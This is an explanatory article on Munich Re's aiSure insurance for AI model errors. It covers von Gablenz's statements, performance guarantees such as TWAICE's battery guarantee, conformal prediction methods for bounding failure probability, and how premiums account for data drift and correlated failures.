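# Michael von Gablenz on Underwriting AI Performance Guarantees and Measuring Error Risk

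## Von Gablenz's position and what aiSure insures

Michael von Gablenz heads Insure AI, a team at the German company Munich Re that insures businesses against errors made by artificial intelligence models. Munich Re is mainly a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurance companies, but it also owns insurers that sell policies directly. Its AI insurance is called aiSure. Typically, a software company promises its customers that a model will reach a stated level of performance, and Munich Re covers the cost if it doesn't.

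The *premium* is the price a policyholder pays for cover. In *underwriting*, the insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to take it, on what terms and at what price. The *trigger* is the event or measurement that requires the insurer to pay. *Liability* is a duty to compensate someone else for a loss. It can come from the law, as when a court finds a company negligent, or from a contract. A company takes on contractual liability when it gives a *performance guarantee*, a promise of compensation if its model misses a stated level of performance.

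Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018 and found few buyers, according to Banham (2022) in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. The first policy covered an anti-fraud model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Demand grew as more companies used machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team. By 2023 the team insured both large corporations and start-ups, according to Prosiegel (2023) in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for a reinsurance seminar. Munich Re's current product page, *aiSure™*, lists clients including a company that checks satellite images for deforestation, one that values luxury goods as loan collateral and one that sells earthquake warnings. In 2026 the product also became available through other insurers, including Mosaic and the South African firm iTOO, whose launch IT-Online reported.

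### What von Gablenz has said

Von Gablenz has worked on AI risk since 2018, the product's first year. His present title, Head of Insure AI, is more recent. Michael Berger held it in early 2024, when Risk & Insurance interviewed him for *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). The earliest dated use of the title found for von Gablenz is in Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026), published on 27 February. No announcement of a handover was found, so the change can only be dated to between the two articles.

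Von Gablenz has left little on the public record. His one extended statement is an undated interview with his employer, Munich Re, titled *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*. He also gave a two-sentence comment on the Mosaic partnership, which Insurance Edge and Reinsurance News both printed. Almost all the details of how the insurance works come from his colleagues, mainly Berger, or from Munich Re's product pages. Von Gablenz now runs the product they describe and may well agree with all of it, but the descriptions are not his own.

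In the interview, von Gablenz tells business leaders to stop treating AI as only a technology problem. "Think of it as a risk management challenge," he says, and he asks companies to bring to it the rigor they already apply to financial controls. This fairly modest claim assumes only that AI failures cost money and that a company can plan for them, not that AI is especially dangerous or safe.

His case for a new kind of insurance is that existing policies do not always cover the losses when AI goes wrong. A company may be unprotected, he says, if a model makes a flawed underwriting decision or a generative tool's output infringes a copyright. He is right to hedge, because it is often unclear to everyone involved whether an old policy covers an AI loss. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, told Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, that when he asks corporate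 clients whether they already have cover, often neither they nor their brokers know, because the policy was written before anyone thought to mention AI. Berger drew the boundary more carefully than the sales material tends to. He said that business lost when a cyberattack shuts a model down is an ordinary cyber insurance claim, and that the gap he saw concerned a model that is running normally and makes mistakes.

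Von Gablenz reports that 74% of companies surveyed by Munich Re already use AI, while about 60% of chief executives hesitate to invest further because of worries about liability and return on investment. He calls this hesitation healthy but says it should not stop innovation. The interview gives no sample size or date for the survey, and the figures support a sales argument, since a guarantee appeals to hesitant executives. A guarantee against errors also addresses only part of their worry, because an accurate model can still fail to earn back what it cost.

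The most technical part of the interview concerns research that Munich Re has done with partners including Oxford and Stanford. The researchers studied prompting techniques that make generated images less similar to the training data. They also measured how errors compound when several models interact, and how shared algorithms or training data make joint failure worse. In other work, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from a model's past errors, to put an upper bound on the chance that a model fails. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) and *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), the papers on this last subject, are by von Gablenz's colleagues and their academic partners. He says the team uses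 the findings in its pricing, its underwriting and its accumulation controls, which limit how much an insurer can lose when one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

His position depends mostly on that statement. An insurer can price coverage for a model if research can bound its chance of failure. Without such a bound, the advice to manage AI as a risk still stands, but the premium would be closer to a guess.

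### Why a model's errors need their own cover

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. When it produces a wrong result, an engineer can usually trace the result to a defect and repair it. A trained model has learned its behavior from examples, and its answer to a new case is in effect an informed estimate. Bärnreuther puts the difference as one between deterministic and probabilistic systems: a model may be right 99.5% of the time, but nobody can say that it will be right every time. (The word "probabilistic" can mislead here. Many models return the same output whenever they receive the same input. What remains a matter of chance is whether the next input will be one the model gets wrong.)

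This matters for insurance because a model can make errors even when everyone has done their job. Suppose a fraud model checks 10,000 payments a month and misjudges one in 200 on average. It will make about 50 mistakes in a typical month, but in roughly one month in eleven it will make 60 or more by chance alone. Berger described a real claim of this kind. By chance, a client's fraud detection model received a larger share of difficult cases than its training data had contained. Its performance dropped, and Munich Re paid, though the data science team had done nothing wrong. Munich Re had also paid a claim after the data themselves changed, but Berger said that as of early 2024 the company had not seen a loss caused by a mistake by the people who built the model.

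Conventional liability insurance is a poor fit for such losses. It generally pays when the policyholder owes damages to someone else, which often depends on negligence or some other legal fault. Berger argues that a model can lose its user money without any negligence, so aiSure does not require legal liability. On the aiSure page, Munich Re describes AI as both probabilistic and "systematic", because a model repeats the same kind of mistake until someone notices and corrects it. Munich Re therefore aims the product at frequent errors that are individually small but add up, whereas traditional casualty insurance focuses on rare catastrophes.

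Businesses do not usually insure against frequent small losses. A shop, for example, budgets for breakages. Similarly, a company with a known and steady error rate gains little from insurance, because the insurer will charge at least the expected cost of the errors and the company will just be paying it in advance. Insurance is worth more when the error rate can jump, or when the buyer of a model cannot judge it and wants someone with money at stake to vouch for it. The second situation seems to account for much of aiSure's business.

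### Cover for those who sell models and for those who use them

Munich Re's cover for AI vendors, called Contractual Liabilities, reimburses a vendor for what it has to pay under a performance guarantee to its customers. Bärnreuther said in 2025 that the team was seeing more business from vendors than from companies insuring their own use of AI. Most of these vendors are start-ups that may have a good product but are too new for a large company to trust. Bärnreuther compares the insurer's role to that of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company whose approval customers recognize, except that Munich Re also pays if its approval proves mistaken. Munich Re hopes that customers will then skip the long trials they would otherwise demand.

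*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses public material to describe part of the contract's structure. The vendor is the insured, and its customers are the "guarantee holders". The premium rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has a payout limit, and the vendor reports on performance during the policy. The paper did not examine signed policies, so their wording may differ in ways that matter to a claimant. Bärnreuther says the policies generally run for one year and the team still assesses every case individually. An applicant first fills in a form about the use, the model and how performance is measured. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built the model.

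The cover for companies that use AI themselves, whether they built the model or bought it, has the name Own Damages. No customer or guarantee stands in the middle, and the policy pays the company for its own losses. Munich Re's example is a car manufacturer that lets a model carry out the final quality check. If the model's error rate drifts past an agreed threshold and substandard cars leave the factory, the policy covers the resulting loss. (A further version, General Liability, deals with lawsuits, for instance over discrimination by a hiring model.)

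Munich Re has also marketed cover for users under the name aiSelf, and its example shows how much depends on how an error is defined. In Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". That standard is sensible for a bank deciding whether to automate, but it is much harder to apply than a threshold, because competent valuers disagree and someone has to establish what one would have said about the same house on the same day.

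### Two ways to trigger a payment

Berger described two possible triggers: the policy can pay for each error the model makes, or it can pay when a statistic about errors crosses an agreed threshold, such as a monthly error rate above 1%. In both cases it pays "regardless of what the underlying reason is", so the parties have to agree on the measurement but not on whether bad luck, changed data or poor design caused the shortfall.

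Whether the policy pays for each error or only above a threshold determines who bears the routine mistakes. The fraud model makes 50 errors in a typical month. If the policy pays for each one, the insurer expects to make 50 payments a month and must collect at least their total in premiums. With a threshold of 70 errors, the vendor or user bears the routine mistakes and the insurer pays only in bad months. A threshold policy should therefore be cheaper. However, it doesn't compensate a customer for a costly error in an otherwise normal month, so it is a poor fit for a vendor whose customers each care about one decision. Payment per error probably suits cases where errors are rare or the payment for each is small and fixed.

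### A battery guarantee, from promise to claim

TWAICE, a software company in Munich, estimates the state of health of lithium-ion batteries, which is roughly how much of its original capacity a battery retains. A carmaker or fleet operator needs this figure to decide when to replace a battery. Berger told Carrier Management that the manual alternative, removing the battery and testing it at a plant or in a laboratory, is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. TWAICE instead gets its estimate from a "digital twin" of each battery, a simulation that it continually updates with data from the real one.

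In December 2022 Twaice began to guarantee the results of its battery analysis, according to electrive's *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022). Munich Re evaluated the analytics beforehand, and its subsidiary Great Lakes provided the insurance. If the estimate of a battery's state of health is off by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times the price paid.

Published accounts conflict on whether the compensation is eight times the price of the battery or of the analytics. Carrier Management printed Berger's remark with the words "for the battery" added in brackets, which would make the compensation enormous. TWAICE promised eight times the amount paid for the analytics, and Bärnreuther's later account agrees, giving the figure as eight times what the customer paid TWAICE for the battery in question. The bracketed words look like an editor's mistake.

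A claim might run as follows, with invented figures. A fleet operator pays TWAICE €100 to monitor a battery, and TWAICE estimates its state of health at 88%. The operator doubts the estimate and has the battery tested by the method the guarantee specifies, which gives 84%. The error is larger than the guarantee allows, so the operator reports it to TWAICE with the test result as proof. TWAICE then owes the operator €800, and nobody has to show that it was careless. It pays the operator, takes the proof of loss to the insurer and recovers the money. Bärnreuther gave this order of events for such guarantees, with the customer claiming from the vendor and the vendor from the insurer.

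The operator receives €800 whether the bad estimate cost it €50 or €5,000. A fixed sum keeps the claim simple and caps the insurer's loss on each battery at a known amount, but it doesn't fully compensate an operator that lost more. If one estimate in 100 misses the margin and every miss leads to a claim, payouts average 8% of TWAICE's fees. At one miss in eight, they would equal the fees. Many misses will probably go unclaimed, because the customer bought the estimate to avoid the test that would expose the error. An insurer that judged the model only by its claims record would therefore overestimate its accuracy.

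The Viennese company raicoon, whose software monitors solar plants, guaranteed that its system would detect 100% of faults with zero false alarms (raicoon, 2023). If the system missed a fault or raised a false alarm, raicoon promised to compensate the customer's whole loss, and a Munich Re company would then reimburse raicoon. The payment therefore depends on the actual loss, which someone has to calculate, whereas TWAICE's customers receive a set multiple of a fee.

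A promise of 100% is better read as a promise to pay from the first error onward, limited to what raicoon calls measurable faults. A claim that the model never errs would contradict what Berger and Bärnreuther say about probabilistic systems. When Deighan and Diesinger asked Bärnreuther whether such an ambitious guarantee had worried him, he replied that raicoon had a lot of data, which made the team confident, and that the price depends on whether the vendor chooses to guarantee 100% or 99%.

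## How an error rate is estimated before cover is written

Raicoon's data gave Munich Re confidence because an insurer has to judge a model's future errors largely from its past ones. Past data show the *error rate*, the share of outputs that were wrong by a definition fixed in advance. The insurer wants to know the *failure probability*, the chance that the model's next output will be wrong, or off by more than an agreed margin. It has to estimate that probability because nobody can observe it directly.

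Munich Re's staff first review how the client built and maintains the model, and note what could go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data. They then use records of the model's performance to estimate how likely it is to fall short in future.

### Settling what counts as an error

On the application form, the client names the model's use and a measure of its performance, and these determine what any later error rate will mean. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. A model that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud, so overall accuracy would be a useless basis for a guarantee. *Insuring Generative AI*, a Munich Re white paper, describes a better guarantee, that a vendor's model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. A model could still meet that target by blocking many honest customers, unless the parties also agree on a limit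 for false alarms.

The insurer's data scientists and the client's then work out together where the model performs reliably. Berger told Emerj that Munich Re cannot guarantee performance outside this scope. The data scientists also review how the client generates its data, how people label the data with the correct answers, and whether the labelling will stay consistent while the model is in use. Berger mentioned a client whose model flags harmful social media posts for human moderators. If the people who label such posts become stricter, the measured error rate can rise even though the model has not changed.

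In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger said that the process requires cooperation and transparency from the client but works for any black-box model. The insurer doesn't need to know how a model reaches its answers if it can compare enough of them with the correct answers. But it depends for most of that evidence on the client, who has an interest in a low premium. Mosaic, which sells cover backed by aiSure, says in Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* that its underwriters look at the model, what it does and how people use its outputs.

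### Test data, stress tests and monitoring

A long record helps only if it resembles the cases the model will be used on. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a credit model built on existing cardholders, who are mostly male and fairly old, that a lender then applies to younger applicants and more women. Developers usually test a model on randomly chosen examples that they kept out of training, but here those examples come from the same cardholders, so the test would not measure the error rate among the new applicants. Munich Re, writing about generative models, says that a test should cover the whole range of inputs or at least a representative sample, and this holds for any model.

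Munich Re has published little about its robustness tests. Prosiegel lists three kinds of performance data that the underwriters review: stress test results, variation over time and variation over subsets of the data. An invented example shows why subsets matter. A vendor tests a battery model on 999 batteries, and the estimate falls outside the agreed margin for 39 of them, an error rate of 3.9%. But 100 of the batteries are old, and these account for 21 of the 39 misses. The error rate is 21% for old batteries and 2% for the rest. An insurer that looked only at the overall figure would underestimate the error rate for a customer with old batteries.

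Prosiegel's slides do not describe the stress tests or the results a model must achieve to qualify. A stress test could use blurred images, extreme values or data from a past crisis, and each would test for a different weakness. *Insuring Generative AI* refers readers to another white paper, *De-Risking AI Ventures*, for details of Munich Re's technical review.

The review assesses a model's "predictive robustness", Munich Re's term for how likely the model is to underperform and by how much. Alexandra Matthews, an underwriter on the team, explained in PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2* (2024), an insurance podcast, that a model's consistency matters more to the team than its initial quality. This makes sense for a policy that pays only when errors exceed a threshold. If the threshold is a monthly error rate of 6%, a model with a 5% error rate every month never causes a claim, but one that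 averages 3% with occasional months at 8% does. Berger told Emerj that his team tries to establish the whole probability distribution of the performance measure, not only its average.

A test measures the model's performance only on the day it is run, so the underwriters also ask how the client will notice a decline and what it can do about it. Matthews adds that they consider whether the client can measure or exclude outside influences on the model. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that the team looks at how the client develops, deploys and monitors the model, and whether it could retrain quickly and have an update running the next day if something like the Covid pandemic happened again. He also spoke of getting a feeling for the client's team and trusting it, so this part of the assessment evidently depends on judgment.

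### From past errors to a failure probability

In the Munich Re interview, von Gablenz says his team can "statistically bound the failure probability" of a model. This claim rests on conformal prediction, which is normally used instead to put a range around each prediction. The user picks a probability, say 90%, and the range contains the true answer at least that often.

It needs a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. For each of the 999 batteries in the earlier example, the analyst records how far the model's estimate was from the true value, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th smallest error is 1.5 percentage points, the range for any new battery is the model's estimate plus or minus 1.5 points, and it will contain the true value with a probability of at least 90%.

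If the new battery comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration error. The analyst does not have to assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other shape, so statisticians call the method distribution-free. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the new and old cases would not change their probabilities.

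A performance guarantee fixes the margin, and the insurer has to estimate the probability that the model's error will exceed it. Conformal prediction normally works the other way, calculating a range from a chosen probability. Singh and colleagues reversed this procedure, developing an idea from Drew Prinster, Anqi Liu and Suchi Saria. They look for the widest conformal range that fits inside the agreed margin and use that range's failure probability as their estimate. Their first example is a model that predicts battery health.

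In the battery example, 39 errors lie outside the margin and 960 lie inside it. The widest range that fits therefore uses the 960th smallest error. It misses the true value in at most 40 of the 1,000 possible places, so the estimate is

(39 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 4.0%.

The range lies within the margin, so any true value outside the margin is also outside the range. The probability that the model fails is therefore no higher than the probability that the true value falls outside the range.

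For a fixed margin and unchanged data, the method counts the misses and adds one to both that count and the number of examples. The plain error rate, 39 out of 999, is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Adding one raises the average slightly, to (*np* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *p* is the true failure probability and *n* is the number of examples in the calibration set. This average is never less than *p*. Singh and colleagues call such an estimate *conservative* because it doesn't understate the risk. They also ask that it be close to the truth, since an estimate of 100% would be conservative for every model but useless for most.

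The method becomes more useful when the margin varies. An engineer may accept an error of up to 10% of the predicted value, so larger predictions have a wider margin. The failure probability must then be calculated for each of many inputs and averaged. These extra inputs need no labels, which saves the client money if correct answers are expensive to obtain.

### An average over inputs and calibration sets

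The guarantee averages over inputs, so an estimate of 4.0% is consistent with a 21% error rate on old batteries. It also averages over the calibration sets the client might have collected. If a model's true failure probability is exactly 4%, about four in ten calibration sets of 999 will by chance contain fewer misses than usual and produce an estimate below 4%.

Singh and colleagues state explicitly that the bound holds on average. This is their main correction to Prinster, Liu and Saria, who had read it as applying to a single input and a single calibration set. An insurer with many unrelated policies can accept an average guarantee, because its overestimates and underestimates will tend to cancel out. One that wanted assurance about a particular model would need a larger figure. A standard 95% upper confidence limit for 39 misses in 999 is about 5.1%, and the premium has to allow for the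 difference between that and the average figure.

To check the theory, Singh and colleagues simulated data for which they could calculate the true failure probability. The outcome averaged about 85, and a prediction counted as a failure if it was off by more than 10. Random noise would make even a perfect model fail nearly 5% of the time. They ran 100 trials at each of several dataset sizes, from 100 to 1,000 points, with four types of model: linear regression, support vector regression, nearest neighbors and polynomial regression. The average estimated failure probability was above the true value for every model and dataset size.

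They also compared ways of obtaining the calibration errors. Split conformal prediction, the version described above, sets some data aside and trains on the rest. Jackknife+ retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out one example each time and measuring the error on it. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average and varied less from trial to trial, but its theoretical guarantee is weaker, because the true failure probability may be up to twice the average estimate. An insurer would have to choose between the stronger guarantee and the better experimental results, although the gap between the methods narrowed as the datasets grew.

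### When the inputs change

The estimate assumes that the mix of cases in use will match the calibration set. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. A vendor that sells its battery model to a company with older vehicles has this problem. If half of the new customer's batteries are old, the same model's overall error rate rises from 3.9% to 11.5%, even though its error rates are still 21% on old batteries and 2% on newer ones.

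Singh and colleagues correct for this by weighting the calibration errors. An error counts for more if inputs of its kind are more common in use than in the calibration set, and for less if they are less common. Old batteries make up a tenth of the calibration set and half of the new fleet, so each error on an old battery counts as about five errors. Each remaining error counts as a little more than half an error. The weighted total gives the correct 11.5%, before a small upward adjustment that keeps the estimate conservative.

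A second simulation used 1,000 data points and the polynomial model, with inputs that drifted increasingly far from the original ones. While the shift was small, every version of the method gave conservative and accurate results. As the shift grew, the unweighted versions began to understate the risk on average, and only the weighted ones remained conservative. The weighted estimates also varied much more from trial to trial when the shift was large.

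This was an easier test than an insurer would face, because the researchers gave the weighted methods the exact size of the shift. In practice, someone has to estimate it by comparing old inputs with new ones, and any mistake carries over into the failure probability. A new customer can often supply a sample of its present inputs, but neither side knows before the policy starts what next year's inputs will look like. Weighting also requires the calibration set to contain some inputs of every kind the model will receive. If the new fleet uses a battery chemistry that the vendor has never tested, the calibration set has no errors for that chemistry to weight. Weighting does not help with concept drift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes.

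### Models that choose among classes

Many insured models, such as fraud detectors and image classifiers, pick one label from a list rather than predict a number, so each answer is either right or wrong. Ghandwani and colleagues adapted the reversed method to these models but could not extend the proof to them.

When a model predicts a number, the safe procedure is to find a conformal range inside the agreed margin. A classifier predicts a single label, and the only smaller set is the empty one, so the same procedure would often produce a needlessly high estimate. Ghandwani and colleagues instead look for the smallest conformal set that contains the model's answer. If that set also contains other labels, it is right more often than the answer alone, so its failure probability could underestimate the model's error rate. They say it is unclear whether the estimate can be proved conservative.

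They therefore relied on experiments with five image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102, ImageNet and Places365. They randomly split each collection into a calibration set and a test set 100 times and compared the average estimate with the share of test images that the model mislabelled. The competing methods were based on the classifier's confidence in its answers. One used that confidence without adjustment, although classifiers are often overconfident. The others first adjusted it to match how often the model had been right on the calibration set.

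No method was best on every collection. The conformal method generally did best on the three with fewer labels. On ImageNet and Places365, histogram binning, a simple adjustment that groups predictions by confidence and corrects each group, was more accurate. The conformal estimates for ImageNet were too high, though for an insurer this is a safer error than understating the risk. Isotonic regression, a related but more flexible method, was often accurate but tended to understate the risk. With small calibration sets, the conformal method still performed well, but histogram binning could understate the risk.

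Ghandwani and colleagues conclude that the conformal method was conservative throughout, though in discussing CIFAR-100 they claim this only for most models. Two features of the study limit its use for underwriting. Even the most accurate classifier mislabelled about 12% of images when it had to name a single class, so the results may not carry over to a vendor that wants to guarantee 99% accuracy. The study also doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of counting errors in the calibration set, which already has the correct labels.

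Von Gablenz claims more than this evidence supports. He says that conformal prediction can bound the failure probability of predictive models, "including multi-class classification algorithms". This is a fair summary of a theorem about averages for models that predict numbers, but for classifiers the 
estimates have only usually been conservative in experiments. He also calls the approach "data-distribution agnostic", which is technically correct because nobody has to assume a shape for the distribution. But a business leader could easily take the phrase to mean that the method still works when the data change, a problem Ghandwani and colleagues leave to future work. He mentions healthcare and engineering as areas of use, whereas both papers tested the method on simulated data or standard image collections.

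Von Gablenz may have been more cautious in an interview with *China Banking and Insurance News*. Munich Re's short summary of it, in *Generating content with AI*, mentions technical challenges in quantifying failure rates and data drift. The same page lists the team's later research, including conformal methods for language models given unfamiliar data and a paper, accepted for a 2026 conference, on prediction intervals that satisfy a fairness requirement. Munich Re does not say that either project supplies the missing proof for classifiers.

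Bellotti and Zhao are enthusiastic about conformal prediction but recommend checking its results against real outcomes, because the guarantee fails if the data are not exchangeable or a programmer makes a mistake. In one experiment they report, the conformal ranges contained the true value slightly less often than they should have.

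## How a guarantee is priced when data change and models fail together

An insurer can use a failure probability to calculate how many errors to expect. To set a premium, it also has to decide which errors it will pay for and assess how far the actual number might differ from the expected one.

### From an error rate to a premium

Prosiegel's slides compare AI insurance to reinsurance. A reinsurer treats an insurer's policies as one portfolio, expects a certain level of claims, and pays when claims exceed that level. Munich Re likewise treats a model's predictions as a portfolio with a statistical error rate and covers "the risk of errors above expectation". The slides give no formula.

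Insurers normally set prices from years of claims, but AI insurance has had few claims so far. Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* reports that Berger rejects the idea that insurers must wait for more. He argues that developers already test their models on data kept out of training, and that an insurer can infer the distribution of errors from a statistically sound test. He told Willard (2024), in *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*, that Munich Re won't insure a model if its tests can't support such an estimate.

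Any premium has to cover the expected payout, a margin in case the estimate is wrong, and the insurer's costs and profit. The example below illustrates how these combine, but it is not Munich Re's formula.

A model makes 10,000 independent predictions during the policy, and the insurer pays €1,000 for each error beyond 120. If the true error rate is 1.0%, the model will make 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the insurer pays only if the number of errors is more than about two standard deviations above average. At a true rate of 1.1%, the average is 110 errors, and the threshold is about one standard deviation above it.

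| True error rate | Chance that the policy pays | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | almost none | almost nothing |
| 1.0% | about 2% | about €100 |
| 1.1% | about 16% | about €980 |
| 1.3% | about 80% | about €11,000 |

An error rate one tenth higher makes the expected payout nearly ten times as large, so the insurer needs to know the rate more precisely than an ordinary test can measure it. If the model made 50 errors in 5,000 test cases, the best estimate is 1.0%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, which is the whole range of the table. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 38,000 labelled cases.

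If the insurer averages the payout over all the rates that are plausible given the test, it gets between €1,200 and €1,600, depending on how it weights them. That is more than ten times the figure for a rate of exactly 1.0%, so most of the price is a margin for uncertainty.

A conformal estimate doesn't remove this problem. For the same test, it would be 51 in 5,001, or 1.02%, which implies an expected payout of less than €200. The estimate is conservative on average as a failure probability, but overestimating the rate can save the insurer at most about €170 here, while underestimating it can cost thousands. The mistakes therefore don't cancel out across policies. They come closer to cancelling in a policy that pays for every error, because its payout rises in proportion to the error rate.

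The insurer can also ask for a guarantee that pays only beyond 150 errors. The expected payout is then about €200, even at a true error rate of 1.3%. The vendor gets a cheaper policy but makes a weaker promise to its customers. This may be the only guarantee that a start-up with limited test data can afford.

### Charging for the worst cases

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, a paper they have since revised, publish an explicit premium formula. Their contract covers a company's liability for the mistakes of a binary classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups, such as sick and healthy. The insurer pays up to one limit for each claim and another for the whole policy period. The premium is

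(1 + *μ*) × expected payout + *r* × (tail average − expected payout).

The tail average, which statisticians call conditional value-at-risk, is the average payout in the worst 5% of outcomes. The loading *μ* covers administration and profit, and *r* is the yearly cost of the capital an insurer must hold to survive a bad year. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki set *μ* at 15% and *r* at 6%, the rate in the European Union's solvency rules for insurers.

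For the invented policy above, which pays beyond 120 errors, their formula gives a premium of about €230 at a true error rate of 1.0% and €1,800 at 1.1%. An insurer that has tested 5,000 cases has to treat the rate itself as uncertain, which raises the premium to between €2,400 and €3,000. The capital charge alone does not protect an insurer that has the error rate wrong, because the insurer would calculate the tail average from the same wrong rate.

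Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's case study is about breast cancer screening. The model gives each mammogram a score, and the hospital chooses a cutoff above which it calls the woman back. A lower cutoff misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. In a group of 50,000 women of whom 0.8% have cancer, a hospital using the most accurate cutoff calls back almost nobody and finds only about 1% of the cancers. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki would have the insurer require the cutoff with the lowest tail average. With that cutoff, the hospital calls back 15.9% of the women and finds 67% of the cancers. The most accurate cutoff has a tail average 77% higher, and in a second setting, for women with symptoms or abnormal scans, it is 297% higher.

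For the screening program, the percentages Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki report work out to about $1.1 million in expected insurance payouts and a premium of about $1.3 million. The requirement produces about 7,700 false alarms a year, and a company that had previously chosen its cutoff to minimize average losses would be worse off with the insurance than without it. They therefore recommend some flexibility for such companies.

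This contract differs from aiSure, which does not require legal liability, but it shows how an insurer benefits from setting conditions. A motor insurer can't make its customers drive carefully, but an insurer of a classifier can specify the cutoff, check the decision logs and refuse claims from decisions made at any other cutoff.

The calculation also depends on inputs that Munich Re would have to estimate. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki take the model's accuracy from published ranges and treat the distribution of claim sizes as known. They assume that the data and the costs of errors stay stable during each contract, and that the model declines only gradually and predictably. Some of Munich Re's own claims arose when the assumption of stability failed.

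### When the right answer changes

Some years ago, Munich Re insured a company whose model detected credit card fraud. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that the model had learned to treat short-notice hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. During the pandemic, honest customers began to book at short notice too. The model blocked more legitimate payments and missed more fraudulent ones. The company could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had "several small losses".

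This is concept drift, which is harder to handle than covariate shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank used to see 500 short-notice bookings a month, of which 400 were fraudulent. A model that flagged them all raised 100 false alarms, an error rate of 20%. During the pandemic, the bank sees 5,000 such bookings a month, and 400 are still fraudulent. An analyst who corrects only for the larger number of bookings will apply the old 20% and predict 1,000 false alarms. The model actually raises 4,600, because the share of short-notice bookings that are fraudulent has fallen from 80% to 8%.

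Berger told Risk & Insurance about a similar claim, possibly the same one, since neither interview names the client. The relation between the model's inputs and the correct outputs had changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining did not catch the change in time. The client had let the model make decisions automatically, so it lost money during the couple of months it took to restore the model's performance.

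Such losses can be much larger. Bärnreuther also mentioned a company, not described as a client, that lost more than $300 million when its model kept overvaluing houses after prices fell.

Munich Re's policies pay whatever the cause of the shortfall, so the premium has to include the chance of drift, which no test on past data can supply. The invented policy has a true error rate of 1.0% and a threshold of 120 errors. If some change in the world doubled the error rate for the whole period, the insurer would pay about €80,000. A one in 20 chance of that adds €4,000 to the expected payout, while random error adds only €100. Test statistics can be used to estimate the €100 fairly exactly, but the €4,000 depends on somebody's judgment that the chance of drift is one in 20 rather than one in 50.

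Berger's argument that tests can replace claims data is weakest for drift. Tests can do so for random error under stable conditions, but for drift an insurer needs to know how often conditions change and how badly models then perform. A record of past claims would help with both.

Insurers can limit the damage through the length of the contract. With one-year policies, Munich Re can change the price or withdraw at renewal. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki calculate how long a contract should last when a model declines gradually. If the extra risk grows at a steady rate, the best term is √(2*C*/*s*), where *C* is the cost of renewing the contract and retraining the model, and *s* is how fast the cost of the extra risk grows. If that cost grows four times as fast, the contract should be half as long. In their screening example, the best term is about 25 months if the model's score for telling cancers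 from healthy tissue falls at 10% a year, and 11.5 months if it falls at 60%. They suggest short contracts for fraud detection and longer ones for medical imaging.

A short policy term offers little protection against a sudden change. The pandemic altered travel within weeks, and a one-year policy could have had most of its term left. How quickly the client responds matters more in such cases, so Munich Re's underwriters ask about monitoring and retraining before they offer cover. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki find that adjusting the cutoff of a model whose performance is declining slows the growth of tail risk, but only retraining returns the risk to its original level. Retraining requires recent cases with known answers. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains, so even a very good team will face a delay.

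The insurer can protect itself most reliably by limiting the payout. A cap works even if nobody foresaw the change. But it also leaves the client, or the client's customers, with any loss above the cap when they need the insurance most.

### When many models fail at once

The pandemic changed hotel bookings for more than one bank. If Munich Re had insured 20 fraud models that relied on that signal, it could have received 20 claims. Insurers call this *accumulation risk*. Bärnreuther compared it to insuring many houses in an earthquake zone. He said it could happen with AI if criminals invent an attack that no insured fraud model recognizes, or if the developer of a widely used general-purpose model releases an update that makes the model worse at a particular task.

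Accumulation doesn't change the average loss. Suppose an insurer has 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a given year. It expects five claims a year whether the claims are independent or all happen together. If they are independent, it will almost never see more than 15 in a year. If they all happen together, it will on average have no claims in 19 years out of 20 and 100 claims in the other year.

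Most portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. A correlation of 0 means that the losses on two policies have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. For *n* equal policies whose losses each have a standard deviation *σ*, with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the standard deviation of the total loss is

*σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

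With 100 independent policies, the standard deviation of the total is 10*σ*. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 45.6*σ*, about 4.6 times as much, and the insurer's risk is spread only about as well as it would be with five independent policies. Selling more policies hardly helps, because the standard deviation per policy never falls below about 0.45*σ*. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect, raises the standard deviation for 100 policies by about 40%.

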